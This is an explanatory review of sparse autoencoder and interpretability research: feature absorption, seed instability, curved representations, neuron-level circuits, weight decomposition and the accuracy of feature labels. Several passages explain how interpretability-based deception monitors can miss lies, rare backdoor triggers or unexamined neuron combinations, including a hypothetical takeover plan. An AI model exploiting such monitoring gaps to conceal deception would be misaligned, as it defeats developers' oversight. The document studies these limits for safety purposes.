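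This is good evidence that many features in large dictionaries are not atomic, but it doesn't identify the atoms. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the feature directions. Its size was also more or less arbitrary, so a larger one might well have found different parts.

### Features with holes in them

Feature absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the general feature stays in the dictionary and appears to work. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied it using the task of naming a word's first letter, which has an undisputed right answer. They trained a linear probe to read the letter from the activations and looked for the features that best tracked the same letter. A feature for words starting with S might respond to most of them but not to "short", because a feature for that particular word responded instead and carried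 the first-letter information that the model used. Performance varied widely among the *Gemma Scope* dictionaries, and none matched the probe. Tuning the settings reduced absorption but did not eliminate it.

The sparsity penalty rewards absorption. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" along the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" along (0, 1). The word "snake" produces the activation (3, 0), and "short" produces (3, 4).

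- An SAE with one feature for each direction rebuilds "short" with strengths 3 and 4, so the penalty is 7λ.
- If the "short" feature instead has the direction (0.6, 0.8), it can rebuild the word alone, at strength 5, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The penalty is 5λ, and the "starts with S" feature is silent.

Both reconstructions are perfect, and "snake" activates the general feature in both cases. This works because "short" always starts with S, so its feature can always include the S part. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version, which follows from √(*a*² + *b*²) being smaller than *a* + *b* for any two positive numbers. A TopK SAE doesn't penalize activation size, but it still benefits because it can use the slot it saves for another feature.

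Suppose a developer wants an alarm for deception and finds a feature that responds to many kinds of lie. If the dictionary also has a feature for lies about test results, the general feature may not activate on those lies. Lowering the alarm's threshold wouldn't help, because the general feature's strength would be zero on them. Reading the texts that activate the general feature wouldn't reveal the gap, because they would all be deceptive.

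Even an optimally trained SAE can show absorption. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty must satisfy. A "labrador" feature that is active only when a "dog" feature is active violates these conditions unless the two features have the same direction. The SAE therefore has to turn the hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories, either by splitting "dog" into breeds or by keeping "dog" inactive on labradors. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of features in an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations on text like the SAE's training data, but some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code.

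The lack of a hierarchy in a dictionary is no evidence that the model lacks one. Dorrell also shows that, with no limit on the number of features, features keep splitting until essentially every distinct direction in the data has its own.

### The same data, different features

Dictionaries of the same size can differ too. An SAE starts training with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of one MLP in Pythia 160M, a small research model. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the seed.

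An algorithm then paired the features of the two dictionaries to make the average similarity as high as possible. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. This is a fairly loose threshold, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Even so, the two dictionaries shared only 42% of their features. Dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

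The share of features without a counterpart fell only slowly as more runs were added. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, or roughly 100,000 features in total that appeared in only one run. These were less interpretable on average, but some were clear. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the feature matched to it in another run had a similarity of only 0.10.

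Earlier work on GPT-2 found that over 90% of features were shared between seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that those dictionaries were smaller and used the L1 penalty, and in their own tests both increased the overlap. Longer training also increased it, while more active features reduced it. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun et al., 2024) also describes its training as robust to the seed at three layers and a range of sparsity settings, though it compares only two seeds. Dictionaries can therefore be fairly stable, but the large TopK dictionaries that researchers have favoured for newer models are among the less stable ones.

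Features that recur across runs seem to matter more. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) estimated the probability that each feature would reappear in an independent run, across several models, layers, dictionary sizes and SAE designs. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features had little effect individually and responded mainly to rare surface patterns.

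The unstable features weren't just noise, however. On artificial data with known ingredients, different runs could find the same low-dimensional subspace but divide it up differently. Any two directions that aren't parallel span a plane, for example, and if the data don't favour one pair, the seed decides. (Paulo and Belrose suggest something similar for curved representations, which different runs might approximate with different straight pieces.)

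This is less reassuring for safety than for averages. A trigger phrase for a hidden behaviour is a rare surface pattern, so it belongs to the group that Gerasimov and colleagues found least stable. Researchers also cannot treat a dictionary's good performance as a sign that its features would recur, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also points out.

### Changing what training rewards

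If the training objective causes absorption, a different objective might prevent it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes Matryoshka SAEs, which consist of several nested dictionaries trained at once. The first thousand features, for example, must reconstruct the activation by themselves, as must the first four thousand, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss includes the reconstruction error at every stage.

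In the example above, suppose the smallest dictionary contains "starts with S" but not "short". If "starts with S" has strength 3 on the word "short", the smallest dictionary's squared error is 4² = 16. If it is inactive, the error is 3² + 4² = 25. Absorption now adds 9 to the loss and subtracts 2λ, so it lowers the total only if λ is greater than 4.5.

Matryoshka SAEs tend to do best or nearly best on tests of whether features track known concepts, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The same paper notes that their nested training does not guarantee that two runs will produce the same features. Nested training also makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate, which is one reason Jin and colleagues propose a different penalty.

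For each pair of similar features, their penalty takes the square root of each feature's sum of squared strengths over a batch of tokens, then adds the two results. Take ten words that start with S, one of which is "short". Separate features score √(10 × 9) + 4 ≈ 13.5, while absorption scores √(9 × 9) + 5 = 14, so the penalty is lower when the general feature stays active. The L1 penalty is instead lower for absorption, at 32λ against 34λ. The full method also weights each pair by how much the features' directions overlap, which helps keep unrelated features from merging.

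The preference depends on how often the general concept occurs without the specific one. With two words instead of ten, and before any weighting, absorption would have the better (lower) score, 8.0 against 8.2. Jin and colleagues checked 4,555 pairs with absorption in their trained dictionaries, and the condition for their guarantee held in 88% of the pairs. Other work, including *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) and *Tree SAE* (2026), builds the hierarchy into the SAE's architecture.

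### When separate runs must agree

Cleaner features could still be only one of many possible sets. Identifiability would rule out the alternatives. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines it as the requirement that, with unlimited data, any two training runs arrive at nearly the same feature directions and nearly the same strengths on every token, apart from the order and signs of the features. Meeting this requirement would not prove that the features match the model's internal variables, but it is a minimum condition, because if two runs give different answers, at most one can be right about what the model uses.

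Two SAEs that learn the same directions can still activate different features on the same token. Suppose both learn the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activation (2, 1) is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), but it is also 1 × (1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71). Both sums are accurate and use two features, so one SAE could use the first and the other the second. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, there is always another equally accurate encoder that activates different features.

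They also prove that two runs must nearly agree under these conditions:

- The reconstruction error is small on essentially every token.
- The features that are active on any two tokens, taken together, are close to perpendicular.
- Features occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together.
- The strengths within each combination vary enough.

The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. But OpenAI's fits for GPT-4 suggest that some of that error would remain at any size. The theorem therefore guarantees much less about large language models than it might seem to.

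Nelson and colleagues tested changes to the TopK design that should help meet these conditions. They trained dictionaries of 4,096 features on artificial data and on one layer of Pythia 160M, then measured the overlap between the features active in two runs by dividing the number active in both by the number active in at least one.

| SAE design, with each row adding a change | Artificial data | Pythia 160M |
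|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Strengths may be negative | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Penalty on overlapping directions | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Encoder that works in several steps | 0.997 | 0.38 |

The design that is almost perfectly stable on artificial data has the lowest reconstruction error of the four on Pythia, but it is also the least stable. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to training getting stuck in different solutions. That may be right, but the artificial data were built as sparse sums of fixed directions, and Pythia's activations may not have that structure.

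### The case for atoms

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026) assumes that every representation is exactly a sum of at most *K* directions from a fixed list of *M*, which it calls atoms. It also assumes that the atoms are distinct enough to tell apart and that every combination of *K* atoms occurs with varied strengths. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of distinct directions can reproduce every representation with fewer active features, and one with fewer features in total must sometimes use at least twice as many at once.

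The blue-square example doesn't contradict this result, because the result assumes that strengths vary. A "blue square" feature contains blue and square in a fixed ratio, so it can't replace the two atoms if their ratio varies. Requiring distinct directions also excludes Dorrell's dictionary with a feature for every direction in the data, since many of those directions would nearly coincide. Both theorems can be true, and the dispute is about which assumptions fit a real model.

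Real dictionaries are also too small to contain every atom. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary with nearly the lowest possible loss and the right number of active features still contains the most common atoms, which they call the recovery principle. An atom is common enough if its frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the combined frequency of all the atoms that would be left out if the dictionary held only the most common ones. This guarantee is weak because, if the *n*th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/*n*², it covers only about a thousand atoms, times an unknown constant, for a dictionary of a million features. As the frequencies approach the 1/*n* of Zipf's law, the guarantee shrinks to almost nothing. SAEs did much better than the guarantee in simulations.

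Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, embedding models that turn a whole text into one vector. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features.

First, common features should persist as dictionaries grow. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, again with a similarity of at least 0.7. Second, dictionaries trained on different text should overlap, and they shared 26% to 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, the overlap was at most 15%.

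The third prediction, that general features lost to splitting should return, is the most surprising. In the smallest Gemini dictionary, the feature for words starting with A detected 96% of those starting with "ab". With 2,048 features, it detected 24%, and a separate feature covered most "ab" words. With 131,072, it detected 95%. However, the largest dictionary had 128 active features per text, compared with 32 for the smaller two. When the smaller dictionaries also had 128, the dip at 2,048 disappeared, which suggests that overly strict sparsity causes the splitting more than size does.

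Peng and colleagues apply their theory to San Francisco. Near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Anthropic's largest dictionary has features for other local places, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. According to the theory, each of these features mixes a specific place with a shared direction for the city because the sparsity penalty was too strong. If they are right, a large dictionary with a weaker penalty should separate the two and recover a general San Francisco feature. This prediction is about Claude, but their evidence comes only from embedding models, and they name residual streams as the natural next test.

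The comparison between models is harder to interpret. In the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries, about 11,000 features, or 8% of each dictionary, had a match in the other that was active on much the same texts. That is far more than chance would produce, but most features had no match. The unmatched features could be rare atoms that only one dictionary has recovered, so the low overlap isn't clear evidence against a single correct set.

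Zhang and Wang (2026) use "atomic" more loosely in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. They call a unit atomic if an explanation treats it as basic, so the right level of detail depends on what one wants to explain. At a given level, features and concepts should match one to one, with no concepts missing, no dead features and few features active at once. A dictionary with too few features omits or mixes concepts, and one with too many has dead or duplicate features.

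In an evaluation of hundreds of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the features with the largest share of total strength were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features made up 7.8% of the total strength on an input. Most evaluations give every feature equal weight, so they understate this problem.

### A full map or several partial ones

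Some interpretability researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to check that, for instance, the model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose think their results count against this hope, because it depends on there being one objective way to divide a network into features. Their objection seems right for this purpose, since a developer can conclude that a model has no representation of sabotage only if the list could not have left it out. If another seed or sparsity setting would have produced a different list, sabotage may be missing only because of the seed or setting used.

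Leask and colleagues are less concerned. They see dictionaries of different sizes as describing the same activations at different levels of detail, much as a street plan and a national map can both be accurate. They advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task. This view addresses splitting well but absorption less well, since a deception feature that doesn't activate on some lies is misleading at any level of detail. It also doesn't explain why two runs with identical settings produce different features.

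Non-uniqueness weakens positive findings much less. If a feature reliably tracks deception and changing it changes the model's behaviour, it remains useful even if another run would have divided the space differently. Developers could train several dictionaries to find more such features, and could build a monitor on a group of related features to reduce the risk from gaps in any one of them. But even with nine seeds, a third of each dictionary remained unmatched, so developers would have no obvious point to stop searching.

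## Whether the right units are directions, curves, neurons or weights

Two training runs may produce different features because the model doesn't contain the kind of unit both are designed to find. Every dictionary described so far rests on the assumption that the model stores each quantity as a strength along one straight direction. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every SAE design builds in an assumption about how a model encodes concepts, and that this affects what the SAE can detect. An SAE will therefore return straight directions whether or not the model uses them.

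Researchers have proposed three kinds of unit besides directions: curved shapes in activation space, the model's neurons, and pieces of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterwards.

| Unit | What it assumes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The model stores each quantity as a strength along one line | The model computes with a quantity that needs several dimensions and doesn't split into separate ones |
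| Curve or surface | Related values lie along a curved shape, and the model uses their order | Moving an activation along the shape doesn't change the output in the expected order |
| Neuron | Most neurons have one job that a person can describe | Descriptions fail on new text, or behaviour depends on combinations that the descriptions don't reveal |
| Piece of the weights | The weights are a sum of simple pieces, few of which matter for any one input | Most inputs need many pieces, or separate runs find different ones |

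### Circles and other curves

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that language models arrange the seven days of the week in a circle and the twelve months in another. A line from Monday to Sunday would put those two days at opposite ends, even though Sunday comes just before Monday. The researchers identified the circles by grouping SAE features with similar directions and plotting the activations that each group reconstructs.

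They counted a shape as irreducible only if it couldn't be split into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. A position on a map would fail this test if its latitude and longitude varied independently, because two ordinary directions would describe it completely. A circle can't be split into independent coordinates this way, because the value of each coordinate limits the values the other can take.

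The seven points could still be seven separate directions that happen to form a circle. To check whether models use the circle, Engels, Michaud and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". They then changed only the part of the activation in the plane of the circle, moving it to the position for another day, and the models' answers tended to change to match. This is much better evidence than the plot because it shows that the position on the circle affects the calculation.

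In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of fixed width. The model has to track how many characters are already on the line, although its input is tokens, not characters. The researchers found that this count lies on a curve (a one-dimensional manifold) that winds through about six dimensions of the residual stream. Attention heads then rotate the curve so that it lines up with the model's representation of the line width when the line is nearly full.

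Each dictionary feature for this count covered a range of values, and neighbouring ranges overlapped. Either these features or the curve can describe the mechanism accurately, but the curve makes the rotation much easier to see.

Goodfire's *Neural Geometry*, a 2026 series of research posts, describes a similar mechanism, a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers. Curves also appear outside language. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* reports that images of a car in different positions produce activations along a string-like curve, with neighbouring positions next to each other.

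### Why one curve takes many features

Suppose a model places the seven days on a circle of radius 1. An SAE's feature strengths can't be negative, so it needs four features (up, down, left and right) to describe the days by their coordinates. Six of the seven days then need two active features, and the average total strength is about 1.27. If the SAE instead has one feature for each day, every day needs only one active feature, with a strength of 1.

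Both dictionaries reconstruct the days perfectly, but the one with seven features is sparser. As with the "blue square" feature, training the SAE for sparsity therefore favors a separate feature for each day, none of which represents the circle.

For a quantity that varies continuously, there is no natural number of features at which to stop. If *m* features point to evenly spaced places on the circle and only one may be active, the largest distance between a point and its reconstruction is

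$$\text{largest error} = \sin(\pi/m) \approx \pi/m.$$

Reducing this error to 0.1 takes 32 features, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 315. On a two-dimensional surface, the number of features grows roughly with the square of the accuracy. A larger dictionary can therefore keep improving its reconstruction by cutting the same curve into smaller pieces.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models how an SAE divides its features between curves and other concepts. Under some conditions, the SAE uses so many features for curves that it learns far fewer distinct concepts than it has features. Researchers don't yet know whether real SAEs meet those conditions. If they do, the 12 million alive features in Anthropic's largest dictionary represent far fewer than 12 million concepts, and training larger dictionaries is a worse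 way to find rare concepts than the frequency rule suggests.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied the problem in more detail. A summary of this work from May 2026, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, describes an SAE trained on artificial data containing doughnuts, spheres, Möbius strips and other shapes. As the researchers changed how many features the SAE could use for each reconstruction, it represented the shapes in three ways:

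- In shattering, each point has its own feature, as in the dictionary with one feature for each day.
- In compact capture, a few features serve as coordinates for the whole shape, as with up, down, left and right.
- In dilution, a moderate number of features each cover a region, and the regions partly overlap.

SAEs trained on real models showed dilution. For example, a feature for cold weather is active at one end of a temperature curve, and a feature for extreme heat is active at the other end. Each label is accurate for its region, but neither shows that the model has a temperature scale.

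To recover curves from existing dictionaries, Bhalla and colleagues recorded which features were active on which activations, grouped features whose activity was statistically dependent, and examined the shape of the activations in the space each group spans. The method needs no labels, and they used it to find several clear curves in Llama 3.1 8B. But the summary gives selected examples and no failure rate, so it is hard to judge how much of the model consists of such shapes.

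Goodfire has since worked on methods that look for curves from the start. Its block-sparse featurizers replace single directions with blocks of directions that tend to activate together, and each block spans a space large enough to hold a curve. In an image model, a single block can represent a rabbit, with the ears in one part of the space and the face in another, according to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam.

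A flexible enough curve will fit almost any cloud of points, so a good fit is weak evidence that curves are the right units. The better test is to move an activation along the curve and check whether the output passes through the intermediate values. Goodfire reports that steering along curves changes behaviour more cleanly than steering in a straight line, as we would expect if the model uses the curves.

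### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because neurons seemed too polysemantic to be useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they measured the wrong numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an MLP computes

$$\mathbf{h} = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{W}_g\mathbf{x}) \odot (\mathbf{W}_u\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathbf{m} = \mathbf{W}_d\,\mathbf{h}.$$

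SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The neurons are the entries of **h**, which the last matrix mixes into the output **m**. Earlier work on circuits used the entries of **m** as its neuron baseline, but these have no particular meaning, for the same reason that the coordinates of the residual stream have none.

Arora and colleagues compared the candidate units on subject-verb agreement. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents" and, in a harder case, "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked the units by estimated effect on this preference in 300 sentence pairs, then tested the highest-ranked units on 40 new pairs.

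The test keeps the chosen units as they are and sets the others to their average activity. If *D* is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{D_{\text{circuit}} - D_{\text{none}}}{D_{\text{full}} - D_{\text{none}}},$$

where "none" means that every unit is at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit preserves the model's whole preference. The researchers also did the reverse, setting only the circuit to its average, which should remove the preference if the circuit contains everything relevant.

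Using **h** instead of **m** made the circuits about 100 times smaller, but SAE features still did somewhat better. The researchers had estimated each unit's effect with integrated gradients, which average the estimate over several steps between two inputs. They then switched to RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed for a given input and needs only one backward pass. With RelP, neurons were about as sparse as SAE features, and about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Further experiments on Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters supported the conclusion.

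This is a strong reason to include neurons as a baseline when proposing a new kind of dictionary. Neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. But grammatical agreement is a simple and very common task, and a circuit with few neurons may still be hard to understand.

Arora and colleagues studied understanding in a separate experiment with 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they found 257 neurons with a large estimated effect and picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. The 23 formed six groups, for Dallas, Texas, states, capitals, saying a capital and saying "Austin". These match the groups Anthropic found earlier in a different model with a different kind of unit.

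The researchers then multiplied the activity of each group by a number between −4 and 4. This could change the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Adjusting a single neuron for saying a capital could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 examples.

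Some neurons have a function that people can understand. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, and the same circuit contains 234 others. The researchers acknowledge that even a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### The claim that networks are already clean

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, thinks that most neurons make sense. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he published on 15 October 2026, argues that researchers, including him, misread the evidence that convinced them that neurons combine unrelated concepts. If he is right, researchers could study networks directly, without first training an SAE to untangle them. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

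Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It was a standard example of polysemanticity for years, but Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate it, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a revision on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature.

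Examples that don't activate a neuron are important because the items on almost any list have something in common. The Hyperdimensional essay *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes a hypothetical neuron that activates for sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, all of which Italy produces. Researchers have to test this explanation on new cases. If it is right, an Italian coffee machine should activate the neuron and a Japanese sports car should not.

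Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable when researchers first studied it. Cammarata finds that 99% to 100% are easily interpretable after later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. This is stronger evidence than a single neuron. If concepts had to share neurons because there were too few, changing the architecture without enlarging the model should not have helped nearly so much. However, InceptionV1 is an image model, and language models may have many more concepts to represent.

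His alternative explanation is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and adds related ones during training, whereas under superposition a neuron's meanings need not be related. One neuron in a language model detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The first and last look unrelated, since "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", but "diy" connects them.

### What the audit counted

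The evidence about modern language models comes mainly from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model from Alibaba. The audit counted poles, which are the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity. In the equation for **h** above, the second factor can have either sign, so a neuron can push the residual stream in two opposite directions. Its activity might be positive for one kind of text and negative for another.

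According to extracts from the essay in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for larger models, including Kimi K3, and has promised a companion paper with more detail.

The standard for a correct explanation is fairly generous. It allows a pole with one main function to have small related offshoots, and Cammarata thinks a neuron with two or three meanings should count as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. The percentages also depend on the thresholds he used, as HeadTopics notes. The 90% is less surprising if an offshoot can be only distantly related without counting as a second function.

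Counting poles also makes the result look better than counting neurons would. A neuron with unrelated jobs at its two poles counts as two successes. Even allowing unrelated jobs, only about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole if the poles succeeded independently.

In 2023 Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. Mowshowitz notes that going from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL both times. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning.

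Sampling error on that figure is only about 4 percentage points either way. The neurons haven't changed since 2023, so the increase must come from better explanations, a looser standard or both. Researchers could separate these causes by applying the 2023 standard to the new explanations, or by asking people who hadn't seen the neurons to use the explanations to predict the neurons' activity on new text.

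The number of meanings a neuron appears to have can depend heavily on the method used to study it. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to split what activates a neuron into separate conditions, then groups the conditions by meaning. One neuron may end up with a group for causation and another for prepositions. Because this method is built to separate meanings, it will tend to find several where a researcher looking for a common theme would tend to find one.

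### What critics dispute

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

Nanda also argues that it may be possible to understand part of what a neuron does, but that it will be hard to guarantee that nothing has been missed. This objection would apply even if every label were accurate. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. This seems to be the more serious problem for safety, because a list of neurons describes them one at a time and a dangerous plan might depend on a combination that nobody has examined.

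Two other researchers were similarly sceptical, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

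Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Knowing that a neuron responds to V shapes doesn't explain how earlier layers detect them or what later layers do with the result. Cammarata doesn't claim that labels are enough either. He now thinks of neurons more as control flow, and finds it more useful to ask what a neuron lets through and keeps out.

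He also expects explanations to become easier as researchers label more neurons, since each label limits what the neighbouring neurons could mean. He therefore thinks mapping a whole network may be easier than finding one concept such as deception, which probably has a finer structure that researchers can't predict. But he describes the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs as highly speculative.

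Some people were much more enthusiastic, including an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" and suggested that people may remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had recently discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, so praise from OpenAI's staff is not entirely independent.

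The unexplained 2% to 4% amounts to roughly 65,000 to 130,000 of the 3.3 million poles in Qwen3-32B, which has about 1.6 million neurons. A rare harmful behaviour could easily depend on these unexplained poles, especially if the poles that are hardest to explain are also the most unusual.

### Taking the weights apart

Neurons exist only in the MLPs, so even a perfect account of them would leave out attention. Parameter decomposition can cover both because it starts from the weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

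$$\mathbf{W} = \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^{\mathsf T},$$

where each piece responds to one direction in the input, **v**, and writes to one direction in the output, **u**. The pieces should add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should matter for any one input.

A matrix that doubles a vector with two entries can be split into pieces in more than one way. One split has a piece that doubles the first entry and a piece that doubles the second. Another has a piece that doubles the component along (1, 1) and a piece that doubles the component along (1, −1). If the model only ever produces inputs along one of these two diagonals, such as (2, 2) or (3, −3), every input needs both pieces of the first split but only one piece of the second. Parameter decomposition would choose the second split. The right pieces therefore depend on the inputs as well as the weights, and a piece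 that matters only for very rare inputs could be hard to find.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey train a small network to estimate how important each piece is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then multiply each piece by

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c,$$

where *g* is the estimated importance and *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays as it is, while one with importance 0 shrinks by a random amount. If the output stays nearly the same whatever the random numbers are, the supposedly unimportant pieces really were unimportant for that input.

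The 2025 experiments used toy networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq and colleagues, which Goodfire published in May 2026, applied the approach to language models. The approach has had much less testing on large models than SAEs have, and its developers have done most of that testing.

Researchers can also train a model whose weights are easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. The researchers then removed everything a model didn't need for a particular task.

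One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark. An early layer has one neuron that detects any quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark. A person can check every step. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction loss.

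However, sparse models take roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models with similar abilities. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Qwen3-32B has about a thousand times as many. Studying a sparse model also doesn't show how a model already in use works, although the researchers report preliminary results from linking the two.

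In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam predicts that no single unit will suit every part of a model. He expects researchers to use multidimensional subspaces for the residual stream, where curves matter most, and parameter decomposition for attention, and he says MLPs are already fairly sparse and tractable. His prediction fits the current evidence better than any claim that one unit is right everywhere. Using different units would also create a new problem for safety checks, because a harmful computation could pass through all three parts, and researchers would have to connect three kinds of description to follow it.

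## Whether descriptions of internal states are accurate

Features, neurons, curves and pieces of weights are numbers, and someone has to describe them. The description can be wrong even when the unit itself is good. For example, a feature labelled "lying" may activate on passages that contain no lie, or fail to activate on passages that contain one.

### False alarms and misses

A feature's specificity is the share of its activations on which the labelled concept is really present. Its sensitivity is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires:

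$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept present} \mid \text{feature fires}), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(\text{feature fires} \mid \text{concept present}).$$

(Statisticians call the first quantity precision. In medicine, specificity means the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears.)

In an invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 passages contain a lie, and a researcher has labelled two features "lying".

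| | Fires on passages with a lie | Fires on passages without one | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow feature | 95 | 5 | 95% | 9.5% |
| Broad feature | 950 | 8,550 | 10% | 95% |

The narrow feature misses 905 of the 1,000 lies, but its label will look excellent to anyone who reads only the passages on which it fires, because 19 out of 20 of those contain a lie. Absorption, in which a more specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases, can produce a feature like this.

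Misses are usually worse than false alarms for a developer who wants to use a feature as an alarm. A person or a second model can check the 9,500 passages that the broad feature flags, but nobody will check a lie that it doesn't flag. Low sensitivity also undermines any argument that a model was honest because its deception feature did not activate. False alarms matter more when a developer treats the feature's activation as proof that a model lied.

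### What the Golden Gate Bridge feature usually responds to

The bridge feature fits its label well at strong activations and less well at weak ones. Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern in three other features of Claude 3 Sonnet, also chosen for their straightforward labels. One of these responds strongly to trains, ferries and tunnels, and weakly to instructions about which holes to thread a part through.

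The team offered several explanations. A feature's strength might represent the model's confidence, or the feature might respond weakly to related ideas. The SAE might separate concepts imperfectly, overlapping directions might interfere, or the label might be slightly wrong. The team wasn't very worried, because strong activations affect the model's behaviour most. Rounding weak activations down to zero also improved specificity without adding much reconstruction error.

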